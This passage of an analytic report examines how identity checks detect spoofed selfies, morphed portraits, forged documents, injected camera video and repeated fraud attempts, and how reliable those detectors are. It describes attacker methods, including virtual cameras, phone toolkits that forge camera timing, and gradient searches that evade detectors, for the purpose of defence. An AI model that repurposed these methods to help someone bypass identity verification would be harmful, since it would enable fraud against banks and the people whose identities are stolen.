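| InternViT-6B (foundation model) | 1.6 | 32.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (foundation model) | 12.6 | 31.6 |
| FSFM-FAS (specialist) | 4.2 | 37.3 |
| DeepPixBiS (specialist) | 3.4 | 43.1 |

The specialist model DeepPixBiS made no errors on the Replay-Attack collection after training on it, but got between 47 and 61 percent wrong on the other three collections. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem either, since the smallest of three versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, transferred best.

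These figures don't predict how commercial products will perform, because a vendor can train on many collections at once and adjust the whole network. Lorenz and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what each foundation model could achieve. Still, the benchmark shows that a near-zero error rate on a familiar collection gives almost no indication of the error rate on a new one.

### Learning from genuine users only

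A one-class model avoids semantic shift by never learning what attacks look like. It gives each image x an anomaly score s(x) and flags the image if

s(x) > t

The developer can set the threshold t using only selfies from genuine users. They score a sample of selfies that were not used in training and pick a threshold that only a chosen share exceed. With 10,000 selfies and a target of 1 percent, t lies between the 100th and 101st highest scores. The expected BPCER is then 1 percent, provided that future customers and their phones resemble those in the sample. The APCER stays unknown until somebody tests the model with attacks.

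Researchers have used three main ways to calculate the score.

The oldest is to estimate how common an image's features are among live faces. A developer reduces each image to a list of measurements z, such as sharpness and colour variety, and fits a density p to them, often a sum of several bell curves. The score is

s(x) = −log p(z)

Suppose sharpness is the only measurement, and live selfies follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A selfie with a sharpness of 60 scores 0.5 more than an average one. A blurry print with a sharpness of 20 scores 4.5 more than average and stands out, but a good print with a sharpness of 52 doesn't.

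Another approach measures reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image into a short code and then redraws it from the code. After training on live faces, it should redraw live faces well and attacks badly, so the score is the squared difference between the image and the redrawn version r(x):

s(x) = |x − r(x)|²

An autoencoder may fail to flag a photograph of a face because, if it has learned to reproduce faces in general, it may reproduce the photograph well too.

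The more recent approach predicts a spoof cue map, a grid of numbers laid over the face that should be zero everywhere for a live person and higher wherever paper, a screen or a mask covers the skin. Huang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP*, calculate the score as the average size of the entries:

s(x) = (sum of |m| over all entries m of the map) / (number of entries)

On a map of 16 cells, a live face might give 0.02 in every cell, so its average score is 0.02. A photo that covers half the face and raises eight cells to 0.8 would score 0.41. Printed glasses that raise only two cells to 0.8 would score 0.12, the same as a live face in bad light that gives 0.12 in every cell, so averaging makes small attacks hard to detect. The SLIP experiments fit this, with an average error of 3.9 percent for silicone masks and 7.0 percent for paper glasses, but 19.8 percent for small "funny-eye" attacks.

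### How SLIP learns about attacks without seeing one

A model that sees only live faces could satisfy the training objective by predicting zero for every image. SLIP avoids this with text. It builds on CLIP, which has learned to give a picture and a matching caption similar vectors. Training then combines several steps:

1. The model learns to predict an all-zero map from photographs of live faces and from sentences such as "this is a real face".
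2. It reads sentences describing a fake face with, say, the upper part covered by a mask, and learns to predict a map with a block of ones in that position.
3. It learns to keep the vectors of live, fake and neutral sentences apart, so that the general idea of a face doesn't blur the distinction.
4. It mixes the vectors of live photographs with those of the sentences about fakes, and learns to predict the corresponding non-zero maps from the mixtures.

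In a test with a reduced version of the method, sentences that only called the face "fake" gave an average error of 30.9 percent on an unfamiliar dataset, while sentences that named an object and its position gave 26.6 percent. Huang and colleagues explain that CLIP can recognise paper and masks but not the abstract idea of a "spoof". The full method had an error of 15.7 percent.

Their main comparison uses OULU-NPU. Its first protocol tests each model under lighting and backgrounds that did not occur in training, with these results in percent:

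| One-class model | How it scores images | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQM-GMM (2018) | Density of live features | 75.35 | 18.56 |
| OC-fPAD (2020) | Classifier with noise as stand-in attacks | 38.63 | 21.85 |
| OC-LCFAS (2020) | Learns by reconstructing faces | 43.54 | 36.50 |
| AAE (2021) | Learns by reconstructing faces | 47.13 | 26.67 |
| OC-SCMNet (2024) | Spoof cue map | 20.83 | 26.15 |
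| SLIP (2025) | Spoof cue map with text | 12.36 | 16.80 |

SLIP clearly improves on its predecessors, but a bank that used it alone at this threshold would still flag 168 of every 1,000 honest applicants and let through 124 of every 1,000 attacks. Its lead shrinks on harder protocols. On the third protocol, the average error was 23.2 percent for SLIP and 23.8 percent for OC-SCMNet, with a spread of about three points either way.

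Even these results depend on some knowledge of attacks. Huang and colleagues used the Youden index to set the threshold at the value that minimises the sum of APCER and BPCER, and calculating APCER requires attack samples. A developer without any would have to fix the BPCER first, as described above, and might end up with a much worse balance between the two error rates.

### One class or two

The first protocol of OULU-NPU allows a rough comparison with two-class models, because Lorenz and colleagues also used it. SLIP's average error was 14.6 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for DeepPixBiS, which had trained on the collection's attacks, and 0.3 percent for the final layer on top of InternViT-6B. The two groups set their thresholds differently, but that can hardly account for such a gap, so training on known attacks makes detecting them much more accurate.

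The order reverses when the attack is new. Huang and colleagues removed one type of attack from the training data and tested on that type. They compared SLIP with IADG and SAFAS, two-class models designed to cope with unfamiliar collections. The table gives the average error in percent for the larger training sets:

| Attack missing from training | IADG (two-class) | SAFAS (two-class) | SLIP (one-class) |
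|---|---|---|---|
| 3D masks | 36.5 | 34.5 | 17.7 |
| Printed photos | 38.6 | 40.1 | 25.8 |
| Replayed videos | 40.0 | 38.5 | 27.5 |

With smaller training sets, SLIP did better on masks and replays and slightly worse than SAFAS on prints. Its advantage is real, though calling the attacks "unseen" overstates it somewhat. SLIP was trained without pictures of mask attacks, but its training sentences mention masks and photos, which is information the two-class models did not get. A harder test would use an attack that the training sentences don't describe.

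A one-class model is also vulnerable to covariate shift. When SLIP was trained on live faces from three collections and tested on a fourth, its average error ranged from 15.7 to 29.2 percent. This is lower than OC-SCMNet's 21.4 to 34.4 percent, but still too high for a bank to use.

Huang, Chong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-supervised Feature Disentanglement and Augmentation Network for One-class Face Anti-spoofing* that a two-class model can compare live faces and attacks from the same camera and learn to ignore what they share. A one-class model has no attacks to compare with, so what it learns about live faces includes the camera and the lighting. The differences it must detect are also smaller than in factory inspection, where anomaly detection is common, since a crack in a machine part is easier to see than the difference between skin and a good print of skin.

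One method uses the background of each selfie. The same camera records the face and the background in the same light, so the features they share probably describe the recording conditions. Different patches of the face should all give the same result for liveness. The network learns to separate information about recording conditions from information about liveness, then varies each artificially to imitate new rooms and new attacks.

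Most developers can use both approaches if they can tolerate the additional false alarms. They can train a two-class model on every attack they have collected and run a one-class model alongside it to detect other attacks.

### Synthetic faces

Generated and swapped faces pose the same problem, but they change faster, since a new image generator may appear between detector updates. In *Only Train Once*, Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026) propose a one-class method called FADNet. It trains on 10,000 real photographs from FFHQ, a public collection, and on 10,000 damaged copies that stand in for forgeries. Each copy has three to five kinds of damage, such as blended patches, shifted colours, checkerboard patterns and heavy compression.

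FADNet flags images about which it is uncertain. For each image it produces two non-negative numbers, the evidence that the face is real and the evidence that it is forged, and calculates

u = 2 / (evidence for real + evidence for forged + 2)

The value of u is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.2 when the total evidence is 8. Training raises the evidence for real photographs and pushes it towards zero for damaged ones. FADNet flags an image if u is above 0.691, which means its total evidence is below about 0.9.

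A detector trained without forgeries averaged 95.3 percent accuracy across the 40 forgery methods in the DF40 benchmark. It also reached 97.1 percent on images from FLUX.2, a recent generator that works differently from most of those in the benchmark. But its accuracy was 70.8 percent on one of the DF40 methods and 50.8 percent on images from another generator, DeepFloyd IF, so training without forgeries doesn't protect equally well against all of them.

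Much depends on how closely the artificial damage resembles the forgeries. When Jiang and colleagues left out compression, the average accuracy on DF40 fell from 95.3 to 78.7 percent. They also used forged images from DF40 to choose the threshold. The genuine faces in the tests come from FFHQ, like those in the training set. The researchers report low false-alarm rates after several common kinds of image processing, but selfies from a bank's app would be a more demanding test of BPCER.

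### Morphed portraits

A morphed passport portrait blends the faces of two real people and shows no mask or screen edge. Reconstruction error is a particularly poor way to detect one. *SRL-MAD* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) cites earlier work in which an autoencoder reconstructed morphs more accurately than genuine portraits. A plausible reason is that blending smooths away detail, which makes the image easier to reconstruct.

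SRL-MAD looks for traces of blending in an image's frequencies. It works as follows:

1. Calculate how strongly each frequency, from coarse shapes to fine texture, is present in the portrait.
2. Fit the usual pattern for photographs, in which strength S falls steadily as frequency f rises: log S ≈ a + b · log f.
3. Subtract this pattern, leaving only the portrait's deviations from it.
4. Divide the deviations into rings of similar frequency, and learn how to weight the values within each ring.
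5. Combine the rings into low, middle and high bands, and compress these into a single number, which serves as the score.

The developers train the model without any morphs. Its equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal, averaged 4.76 percent across nine test sets. Two earlier one-class methods averaged 14.27 and 23.58 percent. As with liveness detection, some idea of what the attack looks like helps. SelfMAD++, which trains on simulated traces of morphing, reached 1.03 percent.

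Error rates varied widely around the average. For morphs made with FaceMorpher, the error rate was 0.12 percent when the source portraits came from one collection and 16.47 percent when they came from another. For morphs made with the generator StyleGAN2, the pattern was reversed, with 13.01 percent for the first collection and 1.92 percent for the second. The original photographs evidently matter as much as the morphing method. To miss no more than 5 percent of the FaceMorpher morphs from the harder collection, a passport office would have to flag 38 percent of genuine portraits.

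### Forged documents

The rest of the document is harder to model than the portrait. Every country issues several kinds of identity document and redesigns them from time to time. Each version has its own fonts, background patterns and security features, so what counts as normal depends on the version. Genuine examples are scarce because privacy law limits who may collect and share them. Image quality also varies with the phone, and glare on the laminate or soft focus can hide a forged line of text or make a genuine one look altered.

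Korshunov and colleagues (2025) addressed the shortage of data with *FantasyID*, a set of fictional identity cards with photographs of real people. They printed the cards, captured them with three devices, and then used generative tools to alter the images, as a fraudster might before injecting them. With thresholds set to flag 10 percent of the genuine cards in a validation set, four leading forgery detectors missed about half of the forged cards in the test set.

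These detectors were built for manipulated or AI-generated pictures in general, and a specialist vendor with a large archive of real documents should do better. But the vendor can't use that archive to measure how well its detector works on a card design or phone missing from it. A fair test has to hold back whole document types and whole devices, as Lorenz and colleagues held back whole collections of faces. This matters much less when the phone can read a passport's signed chip, although the signature does not reveal a morph that the passport office accepted before signing.

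### Detectors that sit beside the matcher

Anomaly detection can also look for the computed perturbations that adversarial training tries to make harmless. A bank leaves its matcher unchanged and adds a detector that examines the same selfie for signs of tampering. The detector may be a network trained on clean and perturbed images, or a statistical test of the matcher's internal values. Unlike adversarial training, this doesn't reduce the matcher's accuracy. *AdvFAS* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, and that this effect is particularly clear in liveness checks.

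With such a detector in place, the system accepts a selfie only if two conditions hold:

distance to the portrait < matching threshold, and anomaly score < detection threshold

A perturbation computed against the matcher alone may fool the matcher but be flagged by the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that gets past both. The detector is usually a neural network too, so the attacker can use its gradients in the search along with the matcher's. Adding a detector reduces the number of images that work, but it protects the bank only if none remain or the remaining ones are too few for the attacker to find.

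In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated all ten published detectors they tested, mostly by including the detector in the attack's objective. Several detectors relied on properties that seemed intrinsic to adversarial examples but were specific to the attacks their developers had used for testing. The experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, but the argument does not depend on what the images show.

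Florian Tramèr later gave a theoretical reason for suspicion, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022). Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust up to a distance ε. It accepts a clean image and labels it correctly, and for every image within ε of the clean one it either raises an alarm or still gives the correct label. Tramèr showed that anyone with unlimited computing power could turn this into a classifier that needs no alarm and is robust up to ε/2:

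1. Take an image z that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from a clean image x.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of z for one that does not raise an alarm. At least one exists, because x itself is that close.
3. Return the label of the image found. It lies within ε/2 of z, and so within ε of x. Since it raised no alarm, its label must be correct.

A detector that really worked up to 8/255 would therefore imply a classifier that works up to 4/255. The search in the second step is far too slow for practical use, but the result is a good way to check published claims. Tramèr applied it to 13 detectors. For 11 of them, the claimed performance would have implied classifiers far more robust than any researchers had built, so the tests were more likely too weak.

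The theorem doesn't rule out useful detectors for identity checks. It applies to systems that must accept clean images and label them correctly, whereas a bank can use a stricter detector and send more honest applicants to a human reviewer. The bank also mainly needs to prevent false matches, since a customer has no reason to perturb her own selfie so that it fails to match. But making the detector more robust in this way raises the BPCER, much as hardening the matcher would.

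Later detectors try to make the joint search harder. AdvFAS protects a liveness check, not a matcher, and its two parts share most of one network. The first gives a score f between 0 and 1, where 1 means live. The second gives a correction g, also between 0 and 1, and the final score is their product:

final score = f × g

If a perturbed photo gets an f of 0.9, a correction g of 0.1 lowers the final score to 0.09, and the system rejects the photo. Chen and colleagues prove that the final score separates right verdicts from wrong ones if the corrector has learned its task perfectly. That is a large assumption, because attackers look for images the corrector gets wrong. The proof also covers live users whom f wrongly rejects, but that part cannot apply as stated. A user with an f of 0.3 would need a g above 1 to pass, and the corrector can only make the check stricter, so it cannot reverse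 a wrongful rejection.

The researchers tested AdvFAS on three networks and two face datasets against attackers with full knowledge of the model, and designed additional attacks to evade the corrector. They report large gains in accuracy on adversarial examples. The main change since 2017 is that researchers now often attack their own detectors when testing them, which makes their claims more credible. But the product f × g is still a single function with a gradient, and failed attacks do not prove that no attack will succeed.

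### Unusual customers and ordinary-looking attacks

A facial scar, a head covering or a rare type of passport can raise an honest applicant's anomaly score, just as an old phone can. A threshold with an acceptable overall error rate can still wrongly flag some groups much more often than others. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 genuine selfies used to set a 1 percent threshold come from people with a particular skin condition. Of the 100 false alarms, 40 could come from those 500 selfies and 60 from the other 9,500. The overall BPCER is 1 percent as intended, but it is 8 percent in the small group and 0.6 percent for everyone else. When attacks are rare, such applicants may make up a large share of the people the system flags.

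The best evidence on unequal errors concerns complete identity checks. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial systems with 3,991 people. Two treated all groups alike within the margin of error. Another wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. The study could not attribute the difference to a single component, so it doesn't establish that anomaly detection was the cause. It shows that the problem is avoidable, since some products didn't have it.

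Research on one-class models gives little help in judging whether detectors wrongly flag genuine faces from particular demographic groups, because its benchmarks can miss such errors. Jiang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 98 percent on a set of synthetic Asian faces, but the real faces in their tests come from FFHQ, which is not specifically Asian. A detector that wrongly treated Asian faces as abnormal could still score well on that test. To rule this out, researchers would need genuine photographs of the same groups, taken with the same range of phones, and a separate BPCER for each group.

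Anomaly detectors can also miss attacks that look entirely normal. A careful morph may deviate less from the usual frequency pattern than a genuine portrait from an old scanner. A mule's selfie is genuine, and so is the face in a stolen video. A threshold low enough to catch the stolen video would also reject many live customers, because their videos look the same. Any evidence that the video was injected has to come from something other than the face, such as abnormal behaviour of the camera that supposedly recorded it.

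## Detecting video that did not come from a camera

Suppose a fraudster steals the video that a customer recorded for one bank's identity check and injects it into another bank's. If both banks use the same liveness check, and it analyses only the images, it will give the same result both times because the pixels are identical. With a BPCER of 1.5 percent, it would accept 98.5 percent of such stolen videos, correctly judging that they show a live person.

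Defenders therefore also need evidence about where the video came from. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, call this requirement "camera security" and treat it as separate from reliable liveness. They assumed that the attacker controls the phone, and found at least one successful attack against every one of the more than 80 apps they analysed, which they had collected in 2021. *Living a Lie* (2024) reports weak security in more than half of the liveness libraries it covers, which affected about 40 percent of the apps that used them.

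The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US federal standards agency, warn that liveness checks make injection harder but cannot always stop it. They require providers of remote identity checks to use technical controls that increase confidence that the images came from a genuine sensor.

The phrase "increase confidence" is appropriately modest. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) points out that operating systems cannot verify that a camera source is authentic, so providers have to rely on indirect signs, most of which come from a device the applicant controls.

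### Signs of a false camera

One sign is how the camera responds when software requests different settings, such as a larger picture. A physical camera supports a limited number of formats and often needs a moment to switch between them. A virtual camera, a program that appears to other software as a camera, may resize its picture almost instantly. The provider's software can make several requests, including unusual ones, and record what the camera delivers and how long it takes. Physical cameras also vary a lot in how they respond, so no single response is conclusive.

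Other signs come from the device. An emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer, may report implausible hardware or lack sensors that a real phone has. On a real phone, an attacker can remove the manufacturer's restrictions (called rooting on Android and jailbreaking on an iPhone) and then replace the camera's images. Sergiy Yakymchuk, who runs the security company Talsec, says in Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks* that attackers increasingly alter both the phone and the bank's app, so a provider that checks only one of them may miss changes to the other.

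A phone also moves slightly when someone holds it. Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues trained anomaly detectors on such movements, using 375 genuine recordings from 30 people, in *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). They tested the detectors on 35 stand-ins for attacks. In some, the phone lay still; in others, someone held it up to another screen; and the rest were genuine recordings with the moment of the selfie shifted by a few seconds. One detector rejected no genuine users but accepted 43.8 percent of the stand-ins. Another accepted 32.0 percent and rejected 2.4 percent of genuine users.

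Both detectors caught every case where the phone lay still, so motion seems useful against emulators and phones on stands. But none of the simulated attacks actually injected video, and everyone used the same phone. Rantahalvari and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who holds a phone normally and replaces only its video would produce genuine motion.

### Web pages and native apps

The amount of this evidence a provider can collect depends on whether the applicant uses a web page or a native app (one installed on the phone). A web page can collect only what the browser makes available.

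| Evidence | Web page | Native app |
|---|---|---|
| Camera formats and response times | Yes, through the browser | Yes, through the operating system |
| Signs of an emulator | Mostly indirect | Direct checks of hardware and system |
| Signs of a rooted or jailbroken phone | Very little | Yes, unless the phone hides them |
| Signed statement that the app is unmodified | Generally no | Yes, on phones that support it |
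| Phone motion | On some phones, often with permission | Yes |
| Prompts to the user | Yes | Yes |

In *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, Haider advises banks to ask which injection signals their provider can still collect in a browser. Haider works for a company that sells identity checks, but the question is a good one. If a bank accepts applications through both its app and a web page, a fraudster can avoid the app's extra checks by using the web page.

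Native apps also have problems. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories, which tests biometric systems, says in Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* that most injection attacks target Android devices.

Virtual cameras also have legitimate uses, such as changing the background in a video meeting. The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, lists the use of a webcam plug-in during live verification as a red flag, but Haider notes that it doesn't treat a single red flag as proof of wrongdoing. A bank that refused every applicant using such software would turn away people who just forgot to switch it off.

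### A detector trained on camera responses

In December 2025, researchers at Verigram, an identity verification company, published a test of a detector that uses camera responses. They collected data from 30,000 genuine and 2,812 attack sessions on various platforms and browsers, and trained gradient-boosted trees to tell the two apart.

A decision tree sorts sessions by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the camera changed its resolution within a certain time. Boosting adds many small trees one after another, and trains each to correct the errors that remain:

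score = tree 1 + tree 2 + … + tree n

For example, the first tree might add 1.0 to the score because a camera responded very quickly. The second might subtract 0.6 because genuine cameras often respond quickly in that browser. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) gives a 73 percent probability of an attack after the first tree and 60 percent after the second, when the score is 0.4.

The researchers used 60 percent of the sessions for training, 20 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing. They tried two versions of boosted trees and a combination of both. All three achieved an AUC above 90 percent, but their error rates at fixed thresholds are much less encouraging. The first two columns below are the published figures, and the others are calculated from them and the size of the test set, about 562 attacks and 6,000 genuine sessions.

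| Attacks let through (APCER) | Genuine users flagged (BPCER) | Attacks missed in the test | Genuine sessions flagged in the test | Flag rate for attacks ÷ flag rate for genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 56 | 876 | 6.2 |
| 1% | 68.3% | 5.6 | 4,098 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 0.6 | 5,502 | 1.1 |

None of these figures supports the paper's claims that the detector maintained a low false-positive rate and that providers could use it for pre-screening without much effect on users. Even the loosest setting flags about one genuine user in seven, and the researchers call the strictest setting practically unusable.

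The claim looks weaker still when attacks are rare. In the earlier example, a bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 are attacks. If 14 percent of those attacks are injections, as in Persona's data, the detector at its loosest setting would catch at most 126 of the 140 injections and flag 14,454 honest applicants, or about 115 for every injection caught.

The figures for the stricter settings are also very uncertain. An error rate of 0.1 percent among 562 attacks would be about half a missed session, and a single miss is already 0.18 percent. Even if the detector missed none, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.5 percent.

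This uncertainty could also make the detector look worse than it is. At the 1 percent setting, the threshold depends on the five or six attacks that most resemble genuine sessions, so a few mislabelled recordings could account for much of the 68.3 percent. The researchers report that training on a larger dataset noticeably improved the results.

### What the detector may have learned

Linux computers running Chrome contributed 116 attack sessions and only three genuine ones. A model could label every such session an attack and be right 97 percent of the time without learning anything about cameras. It might do this even without being given the platform's name, because response times depend on the operating system and browser. The model would then flag an honest applicant on Linux as an attacker because of her computer, and three genuine sessions are far too few to measure how often that would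 happen.

The detector may also struggle with unfamiliar camera software. The researchers describe balancing genuine and attack sessions across the three parts of the split, but they do not describe keeping any virtual camera program out of training. The test therefore shows how well the detector recognises programs like those in its training data, but not how it would cope with a new one.

The researchers respond to the high error rates by arguing that camera detection is only one layer, so a provider can run it at a looser threshold and leave the remaining attacks to liveness checks and other defences. The last column of the table partly supports this. If one session in 100 is an injection, a flag at the loosest setting raises the probability of an injection from 1 percent to about 6 percent, which justifies an additional check but not a refusal. At the strictest setting, a flag provides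 almost no information because nearly everyone gets one.

A pass can be more useful. At the setting that lets through 1 percent of attacks, 31.7 percent of genuine users pass, so a bank could spare those users some of the extra checks. But this works only if later layers catch the attacks that the camera detector misses. A stolen recording of a genuine customer that gets past the camera detector will probably pass the liveness check too.

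### Injections that leave normal signals

Verigram's study covers only virtual camera software. A physical camera may respond normally to every request while an attacker replaces its images inside the app or on their way to the server. Carta also lists external video capture cards and hardware virtual cameras, which may not behave like the programs in the training data. The researchers leave attacks that bypass the virtual camera to software restrictions and secure infrastructure.

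An attacker could also falsify the responses themselves. If he perfectly copied those of a randomly chosen genuine session, he would pass as often as genuine users do. At the loosest setting, that would raise his pass rate from 10 percent to 85.4 percent. If he copied a session that had already passed, he would nearly always succeed. The researchers accept that this is possible in theory, but argue that the expertise and effort required would probably outweigh the benefit.

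That argument is now weaker. ID Tech Wire's *Researchers Detail an Android Toolkit That Feeds Fake Video Into Live KYC* (2026) describes software found by Cybernews researchers. The software replaces the camera's images, imitates normal camera behaviour, including its timing, and changes what the phone reports about its model and security. It requires a heavily modified phone, but an attacker can prepare the phone once and use it against many services.

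Cybernews found no evidence that any provider had accepted a fraudulent identity this way, and the toolkit may not have been widely used. But its existence shows that someone thought forging the signals was worth the effort.

### Attestation

App attestation makes some of these signals harder to forge by having a third party sign them. On Android, the main system is Google's Play Integrity. MacDonald and Herwig (2026), in *AttestLens*, describe how it works, and in its "classic" mode the exchange goes roughly like this:

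1. The app obtains a random number that is valid for one request, usually from the bank's server.
2. It passes the number to Google's software on the phone, which gathers evidence about the app and the device.
3. Google's servers assess the evidence and return a signed, encrypted token.
4. The bank's server checks the signature, the random number and the verdicts in the token.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing a token from an unmodified phone, and the signature stops them from editing the verdict. Elliott and Lynch (2025), who manage the product at Google, write in *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* that a server can use the result to verify that a request comes from an unmodified app that Google Play installed on a certified Android device. Apple's system, by contrast, gives no information about the integrity of the operating system, *I-HITL* (2026) notes, so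 a bank has to assume that an iPhone is not jailbroken.

Some independent evidence suggests that attestation is harder to fool than simpler checks. *Can Root Detection Be Trusted?* (2026), from the security training organisation SANS Institute, describes a test of seven ways to hide that a phone was rooted. A simple search for suspicious files failed against two of them. Google's stricter, hardware-backed device verdict blocked both spoofing tools tried against it, and a commercial-style check of the app's memory caught all seven. The test used only one phone and one custom-built app, so it doesn't establish how long the protection will last. The Cybernews toolkit came with attestation material, which suggests that its makers were working on ways to get past attestation.

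*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) points out that current attestation systems check an app's integrity when it loads but not while it runs. Tampering after the app loads may therefore not change the attestation verdict. The verdict also doesn't cover where each video frame came from. Cybernews advises providers to treat a positive attestation as one risk signal, not as proof of a genuine camera feed. NIST recommends that providers either authenticate the camera sensor or use device attestation, but doesn't require either.

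Many banks don't appear to use attestation. MacDonald and Herwig searched 125,421 Android apps, downloaded in April 2025, for traces of Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet. Of the 12,847 apps with "bank" in their package name, 89.7 percent contained neither. Play Integrity appeared in 321, or 2.5 percent. Another 1,005 had only SafetyNet, which Google had shut down that January.

These figures probably understate protection at large banks, since the sample includes old apps and some unrelated to banking. Many banking apps also never verify a new customer's face, and some may use other protections. But the search would have counted any app that contained the code, even if its server never checked the result.

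### Prompts that have to appear in the video

A provider can also ask for something that an attacker could not have recorded in advance. For checks that flash light from the screen, *Face Flashing* (2018) proposed using random patterns, so that an old recording would show the wrong light, and also checking the timing of the reflections. Asking the user to turn their head also defeats an old recording, but a live face swap can copy the movements of the person behind it. Against a live swap, a prompt is meant to make the software produce visible errors.

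*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with six volunteers and two face-swapping tools. The volunteers completed 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks, in which a virtual camera delivered the swapped face. In each session, the system asked for a random sequence of gestures, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face. It let through two attacks (an APCER of 2.8 percent) and flagged four genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1 percent). One more error of each kind would have raised those rates to 4.2 and 13.9 percent.

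The researchers also measured how well a single deepfake detector, not trained on either tool, separated attacks from genuine sessions. Its AUC was 87.8 percent while the volunteers held still and 98.8 percent when averaged over the gestures. Some of that gain may come from having more video, because the still part lasted two seconds and the rest included at least five gestures.

Not every gesture helped. Turning or leaning the head raised the AUC from 84.7 to 92.7 percent against one tool and from 91.0 to 94.3 percent against the other, though with six people both gains could be chance. Covering part of the face lowered the AUC from 91.0 to 84.0 percent against the second tool, which was running a feature that preserves objects in front of the face. Firc and colleagues did not test the tool without that feature, so they can't be sure it caused the drop. Still, a bank that chose this prompt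 because it worked against older face swaps might be making detection harder.

Attackers also took longer to satisfy the prompts, with median times of 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for the two tools, compared with 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions. Response time alone gave an AUC of 73.2 percent per session, which is too weak to decide a case but could add to other evidence. The researchers excluded sessions that timed out and kept no count of them, so the real difference might be larger or smaller.

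*A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) proposes combining random light and gaze prompts with a penalty that grows with the square of any unexpected delay, so doubling the delay quadruples the penalty. This would penalise slow face-swapping software, but it could also penalise honest applicants with old phones or poor connections. Measuring the response on the phone would remove the network delay, but the bank would then have to trust a clock that the applicant controls.

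## Monitoring accounts, devices and repeated attempts

Monitoring compares sessions, whereas the checks in the last three sections are each applied to one session at a time. The same face may appear under several names, or many applicants may use the same phone or sit in front of the same kitchen wall. Dozens of nearly identical selfies may arrive within an hour. An account that looked ordinary may start passing on strangers' money two days later. A provider that has kept the records can notice these signs without recognising any image as fake.

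### The suspect in Murcia

In Murcia, Spanish police arrested a man accused of posing as more than 30 people in 38 attempts. According to the police account in Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, he held up forged identity cards in video calls with a company that issues electronic certificates. When his face-swapping software lagged in one call, the company's security staff saw his own face for about a second.

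Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) says the police have not disclosed how many attempts succeeded. Both reports say the investigation began when the company noticed a series of suspicious requests. Neither makes clear whether the company noticed them before the lag or found them in its records afterwards.

Investigators followed the email addresses and payment methods behind the requests. They found more than 320 phone lines, most of them registered under stolen identities, used in 24 phones, or about 13 lines per phone. The company probably had an email address, a phone number and a payment method for each request. If two requests shared any of these, it could have linked them at the second attempt, but neither report says whether they did. The company could not normally have seen that 13 numbers were used in one phone, because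 mobile operators hold that information. The man behind the requests also hid his internet connection behind VPNs.

Comparing the rooms shown in the calls might have exposed him sooner, because the household spotlights and coloured bulbs he used to imitate holograms may have coloured the picture in every call. Comparing faces would have helped less, because a face swap good enough to match 30 portraits gives the matcher 30 different faces, except during the second when it fails.

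### Limits on attempts

The simplest way to use a history is to count attempts. In the earlier example, an attacker with 38 independent tries had a 69 percent chance of getting past the liveness check. Limiting the attacker to three tries would cut that chance to 8.7 percent.

The limit helps only if the provider knows that the tries belong together. In Murcia there were at least 31 identities, so a limit of three attempts per identity could have stopped no more than five of the 38. A provider can count by other things, but each has its own loophole and its own innocent victims:

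| What the provider counts by | How an attacker starts afresh | Honest people it may block |
|---|---|---|
| Name or document number | Uses another stolen identity | Someone whose identity a fraudster has already tried |
| Device | Changes phones or falsifies the device's details | Families and others who share a phone |
| Internet address | Uses a VPN | Customers of the same mobile network or library |
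| Payment card | Uses another card | A parent who pays for several children |
| Face | Uses a different face swap | Twins, and strangers whom the matcher confuses |

A strict limit on attempts per name also lets a fraudster lock someone out by deliberately failing checks in that person's name. The provider can avoid this by offering a slower route, such as a branch visit, once the attempts run out.

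Honest applicants who reach the limit on attempts are mostly people for whom the check works badly, because the cause of a failure can persist from one attempt to the next. A customer with a cracked camera lens will still have it on the second attempt, and one who no longer looks like her ten-year-old passport photo will still have the same passport. If errors were independent, few honest applicants would reach the limit. With a BPCER of 1.5 percent and a false non-match rate of 2 percent, about 3.5 percent fail a given attempt, so only about four in 100,000 would fail three in a row. A provider should therefore look at who is reaching the limit before tightening it.

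### Linking devices and other details

Counting by device is one form of linking, in which the provider looks for any detail that several applications share. A shared detail is stronger evidence when honest people rarely share it.

Suppose 30 percent of fraudulent applications and 0.1 percent of honest ones come from a phone already used under another name. In the earlier example of 100,000 applications, 1,000 of them fraudulent, a rule that flags reused phones would flag 300 fraudulent applications and 99 honest ones, so three out of four flags would be correct. Now suppose 30 percent of fraudulent applications share an internet address with an earlier applicant, but so do 10 percent of honest ones, because mobile networks put many customers behind one address. A rule that flags shared addresses would flag 300 fraudulent applications and 9,900 honest ones, so only 3 percent of its flags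 would be correct.

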